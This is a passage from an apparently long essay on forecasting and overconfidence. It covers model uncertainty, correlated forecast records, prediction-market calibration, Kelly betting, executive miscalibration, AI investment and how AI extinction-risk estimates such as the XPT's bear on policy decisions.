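Cotra's 2022 revision made her distribution narrower as well as earlier. Her probability originally rose from 10% to 60% over about 32 years, and in the revision it did so over about 24. New evidence can justify a narrower range, but someone who has just found several wrong inputs also has reason to expect more of them.

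Forecasters can allow for the chance that a model is wrong by combining two probabilities:

total probability = t × m + (1 − t) × w

The overall estimate of an event's probability is tm + (1 − t)w, where m is the model's estimate, t is the probability one assigns to the model being sound, and w is the probability of the event if the model is wrong. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk of some disaster is 1%. A minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and would put the risk at 20% if it were not. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%.

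Four of those 4.8 points come from the chance that the model is wrong. If the modellers refine their calculation and get 0.1%, her total falls only to about 4.1%. If they persuade her to raise her trust in the model from 80% to 95%, perhaps by having others check the inputs, it falls to just under 2%. When an estimate is very low, checking the model is therefore more useful than making the calculation more precise.

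The weak point of the formula is w, because the minister has to estimate it without the model. Raising w from 5% to 50% would raise the total from 1.8% to 10.8%. Her trust in the model is also a guess unless similar models have a track record, and models of transformative AI have none. The formula can also lower a forecast. If a model's forecast is 90% and hers would be 30% without it, the same 80% trust gives 78%.

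Cotra's readers would not necessarily have come closer to the truth if they had used the formula in 2020. Someone who thought that, if the model was wrong, transformative AI was almost impossible before 2030 would have arrived at a probability below the model's 8%. The formula corrects for misplaced trust in a model but can't supply the missing fact about algorithms.

### How many tests the record contains

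Shared errors also make it hard to judge forecasters by their record. When outcomes are correlated, a list of 20 questions contains less evidence than 20 independent questions would. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, and n is the number of questions, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This follows from how the variance of an average behaves. Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n. If each pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the n outcomes count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The overlapping football statistics followed the same rule. Twenty questions count as about 1.9 if ρ = 0.5 and about seven if ρ = 0.1. However many questions there are, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

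Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 events, and 12 of them happen. If the events are independent, the standard error of the share that happens is about nine percentage points, so a shortfall of 20 points is fairly strong evidence that her probabilities were too high. If the correlation between each pair of events is 0.5, the standard error is about 29 points, and a well-calibrated forecaster would often do as badly.

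Nobody has measured this correlation for AI questions, and it probably varies a lot. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should be closely related, since a better language model raises both. A benchmark score and a hospital's staffing should be much less related. The relevant correlation is between surprises, meaning the part of each outcome that forecasters did not expect.

The four AI outcomes in the XPT show how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. The superforecasters gave them probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these numbers, about 0.003%, or one in 32,000, and seeing all four happen would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. If they were fully dependent, whatever produced the least likely outcome, an Olympiad gold medal, would also produce the other three, so the chance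 of all four would be 2.3%, or about one in 43.

The true joint chance should lie between one in 43 and one in 32,000, because the outcomes are clearly related but not identical. Both figures probably exaggerate the surprise, since three of the four probabilities refer to a range of test scores. A chance of one in 43 would still count against the superforecasters, but much less than one in 32,000 would.

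The comparison between groups also depends on whether the outcomes are treated as independent. The domain experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%, which imply a joint chance of 0.2% if the outcomes are independent and 8.6% if they are fully dependent. The results therefore favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one under independence, but by less than four to one under full dependence. A single question on which the superforecasters did better could cancel the smaller advantage.

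The forecasters' answers all depended on the speed of one technology, so their record amounts to one or two big surprises about AI, not dozens of separate ones. They may still have been overconfident, since anyone who knew about this dependence could have given wider ranges on every question. If AI progress had stalled after 2022, the same forecasters might have looked good on every question at once, and that would have been equally weak evidence of skill.

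### Slow forecasts fail first

LEAP's open questions are biased towards showing underestimates of AI progress, because a forecast can be shown to have overestimated progress only after its date has passed. The size of this bias depends on when someone checks the record.

Suppose forecasters give each of 60 milestones a median date four years away, and ten milestones arrive in each year from the second to the seventh. The medians are exactly right, since half the milestones arrive early and half arrive late. But a reviewer who checks after two years will find ten early arrivals and no late ones, and may conclude that the forecasters consistently underestimate progress. After four years, 30 milestones have arrived early and the other 30 are late, so the apparent bias is gone.

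The time span of a forecast affects which kind of error shows up first. Company leaders often made predictions for the next six or 12 months, so reviewers could soon mark them as too early. AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a famous unsolved problem. That date can look too late whenever the problem is solved sooner, but nobody can show that it was too early until the 2050s. This difference in deadlines may explain some of the contrast between hasty leaders and cautious researchers.

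Timing can't explain every underestimate. The XPT's forecasts on benchmark questions were too low even though the deadlines had passed when its organisers scored them. A fair count would include a question only after its deadline has passed, even if it resolved early. Many of Todd's examples couldn't be counted until January 2027, and some not until 2031.

### What a million market contracts can show

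A much larger record seems to support a more optimistic view of forecasting. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved prediction market contracts from four platforms, covering 12 subject areas and periods from hours to years. People trade these contracts, which pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Events happened about as often as the prices implied, even early on, when traders had little information.

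This is strong evidence that markets are well calibrated on average, but it doesn't show that they are well calibrated on AI. The study's abstract mentions "systematic biases" but gives no separate result for AI or technology. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), which says the study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that traders consistently overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some highly consequential areas, which it doesn't name.

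An average can hide a large error in a small field. Suppose 1% of the contracts priced at 20 cents concern AI, and 40% of the events they cover happen, twice as many as the price implies. If the other 99% of contracts are perfectly calibrated, events priced at 20 cents will happen 20.2% of the time overall, a difference too small to notice on a calibration curve.

Other market data suggest that calibration varies by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large betting platforms. On Kalshi, four factors together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration: the subject, how far away the outcome was, the combination of the two, and the size of the trade. A trader who knows only that the market is accurate on average therefore doesn't know how far to trust a particular price.

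*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the platform's own report, found an average calibration error of less than one percentage point across 1,141 markets over 12 years. Yet the MATH forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned on Hypermind in 2021 proved far too low within a year.

The two records are not strictly comparable, because the MATH forecasters entered ranges of possible scores and Servan-Schreiber scored market prices. But both could well be accurate descriptions of the same platform. Across many unrelated subjects, traders who are too confident about one event and too cautious about another can be well calibrated overall. Errors are less likely to cancel across questions about AI benchmarks, because a single advance in language models can make all the forecasts too low.

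## Overconfidence and risk-taking

A person may take a large risk because she likes risk or because she misjudges it. Someone who likes risk may know that a venture will probably fail and invest anyway. A cautious person who is too sure of her forecast may invest just as much because she underestimates the chance of losing it. An observer can't tell them apart from their investments alone, but better information about the odds would change only the cautious person's mind.

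### A good bet at the wrong size

Suppose a bettor can bet at even odds, as often as she likes, on an event with a 55% chance of happening, but she believes the chance is 65%. She is right that the bet is favourable, so her only problem is how much to stake.

The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. Gains and losses multiply, so a bettor who stakes 30% of her wealth each time, wins once and loses once has 1.3 × 0.7 = 91% of it left. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which is why the criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth and wins with probability p, her expected log growth per bet is

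p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

At even odds, a bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of it, where p is her chance of winning. If that chance is 55%, her best stake is 10% of her wealth, but she will stake 30% because she believes the chance is 65%.

| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Log growth per bet she expects | True expected log growth per bet | $1,000 after 55 wins in 100 bets |
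|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.1% | +0.4% | $1,455 |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.5% | +0.5% | $1,650 |
| 60% | 20% | +2.0% | about 0 | $986 |
| 65% | 30% | +4.6% | −1.6% | $198 |

Overestimating her chance of winning by five points wipes out her growth, and overestimating it by ten points loses her most of her money, even though the bet is favourable. Underestimating it costs her less, because if she thought the chance was 50%, she would not bet and would only miss growth of 0.5% per bet.

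Some investors stake only half of what the criterion recommends, to be safe. If this bettor does the same, she will stake 15%, which is still more than the full amount the criterion would recommend if she knew the true odds. Halving the stake does help, because her wealth grows by about 0.4% per bet instead of shrinking.

The 30% stake is too high only for someone who wants her wealth to grow steadily. It earns more on average, 3% per bet compared with 1% for the 10% stake, because a few very lucky bettors become extremely rich. A large company with many small, unrelated projects can reasonably care about the average. A company that puts most of its money into one project has more reason to want steady growth, as the bettor does.

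### Entering a contest of skill

People can also take bad risks because they overrate themselves relative to others, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested this in a small laboratory market. In each round, players decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a set number of successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50, and every entrant who ranked below them lost $10. If there was room for four and nine people entered, the five losers lost $50 in total, as much as the winners gained.

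Players were ranked by chance in some rounds and by their skill at puzzles or trivia in others. More people entered when skill mattered, and entrants as a group earned less. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

Because the same people played both kinds of round, the experiment is good evidence that a contest of skill causes more entry than a contest of chance. It is weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason, since people may simply enjoy betting on themselves. Later market-entry experiments help separate the two explanations, because too many people chose contests on easy tasks over contests on hard ones. A general liking for contests of skill would not produce that difference, but overplacement would, since people tend to overplace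 themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones.

### Finance chiefs and narrow intervals

The best evidence of overprecision among people who make large financial decisions comes from a survey of US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of S&P 500 returns in 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011. Each executive gave two figures for the next year's return, one with a one-in-ten chance that the actual return would be lower and one with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. The actual return fell inside these 80% intervals only 36% of the time.

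That percentage rests on much less evidence than 13,300 forecasts suggest, because all the executives in a given quarter were forecasting the same return. The one-year periods also overlap, so the surveys cover only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives who received a survey replied, and they may not have been typical.

The width of the intervals is stronger evidence. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, but the middle 80% of past annual returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than that. Even in the calmest quarters, no more than 59% of returns fell inside the intervals. Executives lowered the bottom of their range when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst at those times.

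Such narrow intervals can make a serious danger seem unlikely. If returns follow a normal distribution, an 80% interval 14.5 points wide implies a 0.4% chance that the return will be at least 15 points below the forecast. An interval 42.2 points wide implies an 18% chance. Even an executive who doesn't like risk might accept a loan that would ruin the company in such a year if she thought the chance was 0.4%, and refuse it if she knew the chance was 18%.

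In one survey, 331 executives also gave intervals for the returns on their own companies' investments. These intervals implied a standard deviation of 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for returns on capital at listed companies. The comparison is rough, because nobody can observe the true range of outcomes for a single company's projects. But executives who were more overprecise about the stock market also tended to give narrower ranges for their own projects, so overprecision does not seem limited to stock market forecasts.

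Ben-David and colleagues then compared finance chiefs' overprecision with their companies' investment and debt. An increase of one standard deviation in overprecision about the next ten years was associated with 0.6 percentage points more investment, compared with an average of 8.7% of assets. The same increase in overprecision about the next year was associated with 1.3 percentage points more debt, compared with an average of 22.5%. The links between one-year overprecision and investment and between ten-year overprecision and debt were not statistically significant.

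These findings don't prove that overprecision made companies invest or borrow more. Investment rose after finance chiefs with narrow ten-year intervals took office, so permanent differences between companies are a less likely explanation. But a company that already planned to expand may have chosen a confident finance chief, a possibility the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out.

Experience reduces this overconfidence only slowly. In a follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) found that executives widened their intervals after a return fell outside them, but not by enough to become calibrated. This is to be expected of people who start out very sure, since they give little weight to a single surprising result.

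### Chief executives who keep their options

Economists have also inferred chief executives' confidence from how they manage their own money. Companies often pay them partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's salary and much of her wealth already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should cash in valuable options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classified chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce this dependence.

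Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, explain a rule that classifies chief executives as overconfident if they still held an option at the start of its last year even though the share price was at least 40% above the exercise price (for example, $140 for an option to buy at $100). By this rule, about 20% of chief executives were overconfident in the 1980s and early 1990s and about 40% in later data, though part of the increase may be due to companies granting more options.

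The rule measures whether chief executives overestimate the value they can create, which differs from being too certain of a forecast. An executive who overrates her projects wants to invest more, but she also thinks the company's shares are worth more than the market price, so she is reluctant to sell new ones. She can therefore be expected to overinvest when the company has plenty of cash and cut back when it has to raise money from outsiders.

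As predicted, investment at large US companies depended more on available cash when the chief executive was overconfident. The effect was modest in newer data from 1997 to 2012. It was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared investment with the same year's cash flow instead of the previous year's.

A better test used the rise in borrowing costs in late 2007, which was unrelated to any particular chief executive's confidence. Among companies with a large share of their long-term debt due in 2008, Malmendier and Tate found that those with overconfident chief executives cut investment more than the others. The difference exceeded half a standard deviation among companies with at least 30% of that debt due, but only about 33 companies met that threshold.

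This design accounts for the possibility that a company's cash flow depends on its investment plans. It can't show that overconfidence caused the larger cuts, because chief executives weren't randomly assigned to companies, and those who hold their options for a long time may differ in other ways. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the option measure with detailed personality assessments. Chief executives who kept their options had many traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence, but they also scored lower on general ability. Investment also depended more on cash flow under less able chief executives, so some of what looks like overconfidence may be poor financial judgement.

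Overconfidence can also benefit a company. Malmendier and Tate cite studies that link it to better innovation, especially in competitive industries. A chief executive who is too afraid of failure may turn down good risky projects, and overrating her own ability could offset some of that fear. The bettor in the Kelly example had no such fear, so her overconfidence only hurt her.

### When people notice their ignorance

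People who notice that they lack information often avoid bets they would otherwise accept, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two boxes of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and the other holds red and green balls in unknown proportions. A player draws a ball and wins $20 for guessing its colour. Most people prefer the box with known contents, even though they have no reason to favour either colour in the other box.

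Heath and Tversky (1991) argued in *Preference and Belief* that people dislike feeling ignorant more than they dislike vague odds. They recruited 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about politics or American football, but not both. The students predicted 20 results in each subject and estimated how likely each was to be right. They then ranked sets of three bets that were equally likely to win by their own estimates: a prediction in their strong subject, a prediction in their weak subject and a lottery. For example, a student who was 70% sure of both predictions would rank them against a lottery with a 70% chance of winning.

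| Bet | Average rank (1 is best) | Share of bets that would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the strong subject | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 2.12 | 69% |
| Prediction in the weak subject | 2.23 | 64% |

The students' favorite bets were the ones that won least often. They were overconfident in both subjects, but more so in the one they knew well. By their own estimates, the students were choosing between equal chances, so their preference for these bets need not reflect a taste for risk.

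Heath and Tversky suggest that credit and blame explain why people prefer to bet on subjects they know. A football expert can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, while someone who knows nothing about football looks lucky when she wins and foolish when she loses. They also found that 67% of 184 people would rather bet on whether a share would rise tomorrow than on whether it had risen yesterday. The odds were no better for tomorrow's bet, but other people already knew whether the share had risen yesterday.

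Another experiment suggests that feeling informed may only keep people from undervaluing a bet. Students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true, such as one about the distance between two cities. Other students priced bets on the opposite statement. One bet in each pair had to pay, so the bets were worth $7.50 each on average. The students offered an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones. They undervalued the unfamiliar bets by about a fifth and did not overpay for the familiar ones.

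Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people feel ignorant mainly by comparison. Their participants avoided vague bets when they evaluated them alongside clear ones, or when they compared themselves with people who knew more. This aversion seemed to disappear when they judged a vague bet by itself. An investor who hears only one company's proposal may therefore be less wary than one who sees it next to a proposal with much better evidence.

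Moore and colleagues (2010) varied the vagueness of odds and people's sense of competence independently in three experiments and found that each affected people's choices. In one experiment, participants preferred a lottery with known odds to a bet on their own ability when the bet's odds were vague because of chance, not because of doubt about that ability.

*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (Golman, Loewenstein and Gurney, 2018) presents a model that could explain several of these results. Placing a bet makes missing information more important, so the bettor pays more attention to it. People avoid the bet if thinking about the missing information is unpleasant, but may seek the bet out if thinking about it is pleasant, as it might be for a fan who enjoys wondering who will win.

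If noticing that facts are missing discourages people from taking risks, people who don't notice will take more risks. The people who read one-sided articles in the school-merger experiment didn't notice that facts were missing, but they placed no bets, so the link to risk-taking is an inference.

Slovic's horse-racing handicappers show how large the effect could be. They were right 17% of the time whether they had five variables or 40, but their average confidence rose from 19% to over 30%. If a winning bet earns a profit of four times the stake, it breaks even at a 20% chance, so a handicapper who is 19% confident should decline it. If the extra information raises her confidence to 30%, the Kelly stake is 0.30 − 0.70/4 = 12.5% of her wealth. Since her true chance is still 17%, her expected log growth is about −4.2% per race, and repeated bets of this size would rapidly deplete her wealth.

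Those odds are invented, and Slovic did not have the handicappers bet. The closest evidence comes from a study by Hall and colleagues, in which basketball fans earned less on real bets when they knew the teams' names.

### Spending on AI

Technology companies are making very large bets on future demand for AI. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Much of this money, though not all, pays for data centres and chips whose value depends on how much people use AI over the next several years.

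Some executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk than overinvesting, partly because the company could find other uses for spare capacity. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg accepted that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he considered moving too slowly the bigger risk. Both men had spending plans to defend, but Zuckerberg at least recognized that a loss that large was possible.

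A company can make such a bet without expecting to win it. Suppose a data centre will earn $400 billion if demand appears, because the company will be ahead of its rivals, and lose $100 billion if it doesn't. The project breaks even at a 20% chance of success, so a company has reason to build it whether it puts the chance at 30% or 70%. If two companies with these different estimates build the same data centre, their spending does not show which of them is overconfident.

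The size of the bet relative to a company's wealth is more informative. With those payoffs, the Kelly stake is 12.5% of wealth for a 30% chance of success and 62.5% for a 70% chance. A company that could survive losing the whole investment may just be paying for a chance at a large prize. A company that borrows so much that a two-year delay in demand would bankrupt it needs to be much surer of its forecast. Its owners may still knowingly accept the risk, since they can lose no more than they invested and the lenders bear any further losses.

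Malmendier and Tate's results are hard to apply here. They predict that overconfident chief executives will invest heavily when they have plenty of cash, but companies with good projects and plenty of cash also invest heavily. A clearer test, based on the market-entry experiment, is to add up the companies' own estimates of their chances of winning. If four companies each believe they have a 50% chance of being the single winner, the total is 200%, so at least some of them must be overconfident. If the market has room for several winners, all four could be right. The companies have not published such estimates, so nobody can run this test yet.

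Results so far also don't fit well with reckless optimism. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have often been too low, including the superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2026. Clubic reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, while its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. That means roughly tripling in a quarter, so the growth may not last long at that rate. But a company that can't serve its customers has invested too little, at least for now.

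High revenue doesn't settle the matter either, because the spending has to earn a profit over the whole life of the equipment. Investors could learn more from the executives' forecasts than from their budgets. If executives gave 80% intervals for demand on their data centres in each of the next three years, as the finance chiefs did for the stock market, outsiders could check how often actual demand fell inside them.

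## Policy when outcomes are poorly known

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. They don't always need an exact probability, because a decision changes only when the probability crosses some threshold. Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a probability p of a loss L. Its expected benefit is p × L, so it is worth taking if

p > C/L

If a measure that would prevent a loss costs 1% of that loss, it is worth taking when the loss has more than a 1% chance of happening without it. A doctoral researcher commenting on Marcus's blog advises people to work out such thresholds first, since a probability of doom matters only for specific decisions.

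### When the disagreement changes the decision

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. According to Hadshar, the organisers also counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Cost as a share of the loss (C/L) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
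|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 5% | Don't act | Don't act |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but they lead to different decisions only when the cost of acting is between 0.38% and 3% of the loss. They also don't show the disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and would act even if the cost were 5% of the loss, while another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

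Few real measures cost close to 1% of such a loss. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, well below the figures that rich countries use. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, and 1% of it is $80 trillion, more than half of a year's world output. A $100 billion programme costs about 0.001% of the loss, so it would be worth funding at either median if it removed the whole risk.

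No programme will remove all of the risk. If a measure removes only a fraction e of it, the condition becomes p > C/(e × L). When the $100 billion programme removes a hundredth of the risk, the threshold is 0.125% and both groups should support it. When it removes a thousandth, the threshold is 1.25% and they disagree again. This tenfold difference in effectiveness matters slightly more than the difference between the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts, yet people argue far more about the probability of extinction than about how much a given law would reduce it.

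The participants' own priorities are consistent with this calculation. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among extinction risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was spending anything yet, and only in the survey after the tournament.

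The rule stops being useful if L is almost unlimited, as it is for people who count all possible future lives. C/L is then close to zero, so any measure with a tiny chance of preventing extinction passes the test, and so does the opposite measure if it also has such a chance.

A forecast of extinction may also be the wrong number to put into the rule, because forecasters allow for what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would probably try to divert it, so a forecaster might put the chance of an impact near zero. That forecast would not be a reason to cancel the diversion. Some XPT participants gave low estimates partly because they expected regulation to work. A government needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which takes two forecasts, one with the measure and one without it. Sarma and colleagues suspect that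 officials make little use of forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show whether a policy would change it.

The superforecasters' 0.38% also depends on their doubts that human-level AI would arrive. When the organisers asked them afterwards to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their median chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 1%. Without that assumption, the same people had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. So someone who is confident that human-level AI will arrive by 2070 can't cite the 0.38% without accepting doubts she doesn't share.

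### The value of waiting

A government that acts today gives up the chance to decide later with better evidence. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1,000 billion, and the government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%. The average is 1.69%, so acting now has an expected net benefit of $6.9 billion. If the government could learn within a year which figure is right, it would act only if the risk were 3%. It would then gain $20 billion half of the time, or $10 billion on average, so waiting is better.

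The disaster could happen during the year the government waits. In this example, acting at once is better if more than about a fifth of the risk falls in that year. The government might also learn much less from waiting than it hoped.

To test how much people on each side expected to learn, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that one of the best questions was expected to close only about one point of that 20-point gap.

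This is an average over possible answers, and a surprising answer could move people further. Answering several questions might also move them further than answering one. But a minister who postpones a decision until the experts agree could still be waiting in 2030. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%.

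Irreversibility can favour either acting or waiting. Nobody can undo an extinction, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But if a licensing law drives small companies out of business, that is also hard to undo, even if legislators later repeal the law.

### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not put numbers such as 3% into a rule like this. They see three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI existential risk.

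A forecaster might count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

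She might instead use a validated model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones happen, even though they have never seen one destroy a civilisation. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. For AI, the outcome depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable relationship to extrapolate from.

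The remaining option is to trust the forecaster's judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it accurately, while the other never states a probability below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. They calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and around a trillion using the Brier score.

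Those figures overstate the difficulty because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. If every question concerns an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 are enough. So researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, but they would still have to assume that someone who judges rare floods and bankruptcies well also judges AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes applies to that assumption.

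The XPT is the best available test of whether a forecasting record helps in choosing between long-run risk estimates. After the first 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. A government therefore can't choose between 0.38% and 3% by checking who forecast better. The test is weak because 38 questions are few and the AI questions among them largely depended on the same technology. More questions resolve in 2030.

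Because the accuracy of forecasts on distant questions can't yet be checked, the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median extinction risk of 0.088%, and the best AI experts gave 0.24%, but these groups had only 16 and five members. If these people are also the best judges of AI, the medians for all superforecasters and all AI experts are too high. But the superforecasters' advantage came mainly from predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them know, and nobody has shown that the method identifies accurate forecasts decades ahead.

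Small changes in presentation can also change these estimates greatly. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people in a public survey who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that it probably affected the tournament's participants less, though nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

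One evening can also change people's forecasts substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The change isn't necessarily irrational, since newcomers may have learned something. The audience chose to attend and started from very high estimates, but a legislator who polled them would still have got a different answer before and after the event.

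The XPT participants, in contrast, hardly changed their forecasts in four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that supports their view when they expect no embarrassing feedback. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his notes and forgetting the question in the meantime.

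### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

An official who refuses to state a probability still has to accept or reject each measure. If she rejects one that she expects to work and that costs 1% of the loss it is meant to prevent, she is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 1%. But she might instead reject a measure because she doubts that it would work, or because she thinks a government needs better reasons than a guess before it restricts people's freedom, and then her decision implies nothing about the probability.

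Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government relies on extinction forecasts to restrict what people may do, such as releasing AI models for anyone to download, because a government has to justify its restrictions to people who disagree. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them privately. Their view puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Somebody who thinks that companies are imposing a risk on everyone else will put it on the companies instead, and no forecast can settle that dispute.

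A reader of their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would increase the risk, yet the essay claims both. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

Describing a risk in words is also vague. "Negligible" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and people who use the same word may want different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that numbers can mislead in the same way. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a number about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists.

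Analysts can also use a range of estimates without trusting any of them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of new technology, and considers forecasts from both XPT groups because the groups disagree so much. If both sets of forecasts give the same answer, the disagreement doesn't matter. If they don't, the analyst learns that the decision depends on which forecasts are used. This approach can still fail if both groups are wrong in the same direction. Grossi (2025) notes that people may not know all the options or all the possible outcomes. A range of probabilities for known outcomes doesn't account for this.

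When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay more than two years later, they wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They also stressed that they support forecasting in general and that Narayanan advises LEAP. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had conceded part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case before the XPT began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) warned that tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

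The essay shows that 3% isn't a measurement and that a law with large costs needs more support than a survey median, but it doesn't show that governments should act as if the risk were zero. The estimate's unreliability is a serious objection to a very expensive measure, but it hardly matters for a cheap one that probably works, because even a very low risk would justify it.

### Why advisers sound sure

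Governments used overconfident numbers long before AI. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Manski (2011) coined the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions, so an analyst who wants a single number has to assume more than she knows.

His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws will cost. In March 2010, it predicted that the health care reform known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter to Congress gave no range for that figure, although the result depended on how millions of patients, doctors and employers would respond. For the following decade, the letter gave only a "broad range" as a share of national income. The first decade was uncertain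 too, but the Office gave exact figures for it because Congress uses them in its budget process.

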